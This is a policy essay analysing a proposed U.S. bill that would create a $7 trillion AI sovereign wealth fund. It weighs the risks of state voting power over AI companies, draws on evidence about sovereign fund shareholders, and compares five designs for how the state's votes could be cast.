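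Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill doesn't give the commission a separate veto or define which decisions those are. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so in practice the commission's directors would have to block such decisions.

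The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, but the commission would probably violate this rule if it made every developer delay its next model. It could more easily require each company to run safety tests than require them all to pause.

Policy Soup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* lists the bill as S. 4825, before the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that members of the Trump administration were already discussing government stakes in AI companies, so the question of how a state should vote such shares may still matter if the bill fails.

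### The dangers of political control

A government that owns half of an AI company could use it to reward friends. Steven Feldstein and Jodi Vittori of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, warned that an American sovereign wealth fund could become "a source of graft" and a way to coerce political support. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, adds that suppliers might compete for a good relationship with the White House instead of making a better product. Companies could also use the government's board seat to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals.

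Military and surveillance demands are a greater danger. Private companies sometimes refuse them. Yahoo fought a secret order for its users' communications in 2007 and 2008, while the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. After its employees protested in 2018, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. A board with a majority of government directors would have much less reason to resist. The bill also reserves one of the seven commission seats for public safety or national security interests.

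The government could also pressure its critics. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and a president whose party controlled the commission might want more favorable answers. American Action Forum points out that other directors could change their positions for fear of retaliation, even if the government's representatives never outvoted them. A July 2025 executive order already requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of political neutrality.

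The last problem is that the state would regulate companies whose profits it shares. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it isn't appropriate. If Nvidia's value doubled, the fund's stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

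The size of this conflict depends on the policy. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so its annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each American. In the earlier example, extra testing costs an AI company $20 billion. The public would bear half of that loss, and each person's payment would fall by about $1.50 a year. A law that halved the value of all AI shares would cut the payment by about $510, and many voters would notice. The bill bans using the fund to rescue failing companies, but that ban doesn't remove the temptation to avoid laws that would reduce the payment.

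The fund would also lack a universal owner's reason to want caution. It would hold only AI companies, so an accident that damaged the rest of the economy would hardly affect its other shares. Suppose the accident destroyed the $2 trillion company and cut the fund's other holdings by 10 percent. On financial grounds alone, the fund should want the testing only if it lowered the chance of an accident by more than about 0.6 percentage points, five times the threshold for Norway's fund. Its reason to favor safety would have to come from the public safety goal in its mandate.

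Schneier and his co-author cite Norway as a warning. They argue that its fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener, and that the government's dependence on those shares has held back climate policy. The first claim is fair. But Norway depends on oil mainly through taxes, its own stakes in oil fields and its two-thirds holding in the oil company Equinor, rather than through the fund's small stakes in oil companies abroad. Equinor is the better comparison for a state that would own half of an industry it regulates.

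American Action Forum also objects that a single owner would weaken competition among AI companies. If the commission owned half of two rivals and the other owners were small, the common-ownership formula implies that each company would value the other's profit almost as much as its own, nearly as if they had merged. The bill forbids coordinated votes, but directors with the same owner and the same goals might act alike without instructions. Weaker competition might slow an AI race, but it would probably hurt customers.

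### The case for public control

Supporters of the bill answer that private control of AI is unaccountable too. Sanders objects to billionaires deciding the future "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, welcomes the bill as a way to give the public, alongside private investors, a voice in large companies' decisions.

They have a strong case against the present arrangements. Outside shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, and the trustees who choose directors at Anthropic also choose their own successors. The commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter and report once a year on the main positions it took on boards. Commissioners could not own AI shares and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. Voters could eventually replace the politicians who appointed the commissioners.

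But private founders compete with one another, and a government can still regulate them. If the same people control the companies and the government, nobody outside is well placed to restrain them. The Intel case supports this worry, because the administration used its control of grants to obtain shares it wanted. Supporters could reply that this shows a government can bully companies without owning them. It can, but having its own directors on the board would make the pressure easier to apply and harder to see.

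Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, also objects to the method, because the bill would override limits in companies' charters and force companies to issue shares regardless of their owners' wishes. Courts might treat this as a seizure of property rather than a tax, in which case the government would have to pay compensation.

Schneier and his co-author share many of Sanders's aims but would use separate policies to raise money and to influence the industry. They would raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use. To influence the industry, they propose a "public option", AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would then have to match the public models' standards to win business. Schneier and his co-author cite Apertus, a model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer using properly licensed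 data.

This plan avoids most of the conflict between profit and regulation, and a public developer could show that thorough safety reporting is practical. The plan would do less about the most dangerous private models. Schneier and his co-author admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the leading models, so a private developer could ignore its example. A public model good enough to compete would be expensive and could add another participant to the race.

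### Evidence on state shareholders

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, found that listed companies' share prices rose less after a sovereign fund bought shares than after similar purchases by private investors. The companies that sovereign funds bought into also had weaker sales growth and returns on assets over the next three years. The gap in share price gains was larger when a fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake.

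The paper concludes that political influence lowers a company's value. Funds might also have chosen companies that were already about to do worse, but the paper tests for this and does not attribute the result to it. The finding is ambiguous for AI safety because a fund that made a developer spend more on testing could also lower the developer's value, which would be a cost to shareholders but not necessarily a harm to the public.

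Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta found in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2010) that sovereign funds are often active owners. Slightly more than half of the companies the funds bought into experienced an event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. Dewenter and her colleagues think that the funds bring benefits such as monitoring and political connections but may also exploit the company, and that the balance depends on the size of the stake. Neither study covers anything like a state that owns half of an industry.

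In 2008, a group of sovereign funds agreed on the Santiago Principles to reassure the countries where they invest. These are 24 voluntary standards drawn up with help from the International Monetary Fund. Under Principle 21, a fund that uses its ownership rights should do so in line with its investment policy and protect the financial value of its investments. It should also publish its general approach to voting. Another principle allows non-financial aims if the fund discloses them.

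The Sanders commission would meet the standards on disclosure but not the one on financial value, since its directors could put other goals first. That would be awkward for the United States, because in March 2008 the Treasury persuaded Abu Dhabi and Singapore to agree that their funds would invest solely on commercial grounds.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, also reviews foreign investments for security risks. A purely passive stake of 10 percent or less doesn't normally count as control. But in sensitive technology businesses, the committee can review even a small stake if it brings a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or involvement in important decisions about the technology. Involvement "through voting of shares" doesn't count.

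A foreign fund can therefore vote for an AI safety proposal without creating a new reason for review. Private dialogue needs more care, because a fund that received confidential details of how a developer builds or tests its models might gain the kind of access that the committee examines. Asking the company to publish its test results would avoid this problem and help other shareholders.

### Five ways to handle the state's votes

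Suppose the state holds 10 percent of an AI company's votes. A shareholder proposes that an outside evaluator test each new model, the board objects, and 52 percent of the other votes are in favor. The result depends on whether and how the state votes.

| Design | Who directs the state's votes, and for what | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No votes | Nobody | 52% |
| Votes with the board | The company's directors, for whatever they recommend | 46.8% |
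| Votes under published rules | Fund managers or commissioners, for goals set in advance | 56.8% or 46.8% |
| Votes passed to citizens | Citizens, for any reason | 52.8% if 60 percent of them are in favor |
| Veto on named safety matters | A public body, only on listed decisions | 52%, because it casts no ordinary votes |

**Non-voting shares** are the simplest protection against political control, and the Treasury mostly used them when it invested in American banks during the 2008 financial crisis. The public still receives its share of the profits, but other shareholders decide the outcome of votes, or the founder alone does at a founder-controlled company.

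The Intel design, **votes with the board**, favors management, though it looks neutral. The proposal in the example fails only because the state must support management. A government that wants to stay out of a company's affairs should give up its votes rather than cast them with the board.

Published rules let a state support safety while limiting what officials can do with the votes. Norway's fund works this way, and the Sanders commission would too, though more loosely. The rules only limit officials if they are specific. A rule to "promote public safety" leaves the decision to whoever holds the office. If the rule is to "support a request for an outside safety evaluation if the company has none," any citizen who reads the voting record can check whether officials followed it.

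Letting citizens cast the votes would take that power away from politicians. But most people would not study hundreds of ballots, so someone would have to decide what happens to unused votes. That default could matter more than the votes people cast. Exxon's program for individual shareholders shows how a company can benefit from a default that favors the board. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could study a few AI proposals each year, but it would need advice from people who don't work for the companies.

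A **veto** is the only one of these designs that could directly stop a release. The Trump administration has a similar power at U.S. Steel through a "golden share," which it obtained in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. The share lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant but reversed its decision after the administration objected, the Wall Street Journal reported.

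The same power could be dangerous at an AI company. A president could refuse to approve a harmless model until the developer agreed to a military contract or changed how its chatbot answered questions about him. A safer veto would require a published technical finding, expire after a set period and allow an appeal to a court. Congress could instead give a regulator that veto over every developer without taking any shares, so the regulator would have no profits to protect.

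### What the developers have proposed

The Sanders bill cites some AI developers' proposals for public funds as support for giving Americans "a seat at the table", but the passages it quotes do not mention votes. OpenAI proposed a fund that gives every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", which describes a share of the returns. Elon Musk proposed government checks for people who lose their jobs to AI, and these don't require the public to own anything.

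Anthropic's proposal comes closest to public control. The company suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, and said these funds could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share its wealth. A fund might influence companies by voting its shares, but it could also do so by choosing which ones to invest in.

Schneier and his co-author suspect that AI billionaires accept the idea of public stakes because they expect favorable policies in return, worth more than the shares they give up. A developer could answer this suspicion by saying which votes it would give a public fund, and whether the fund could use them to delay a model.
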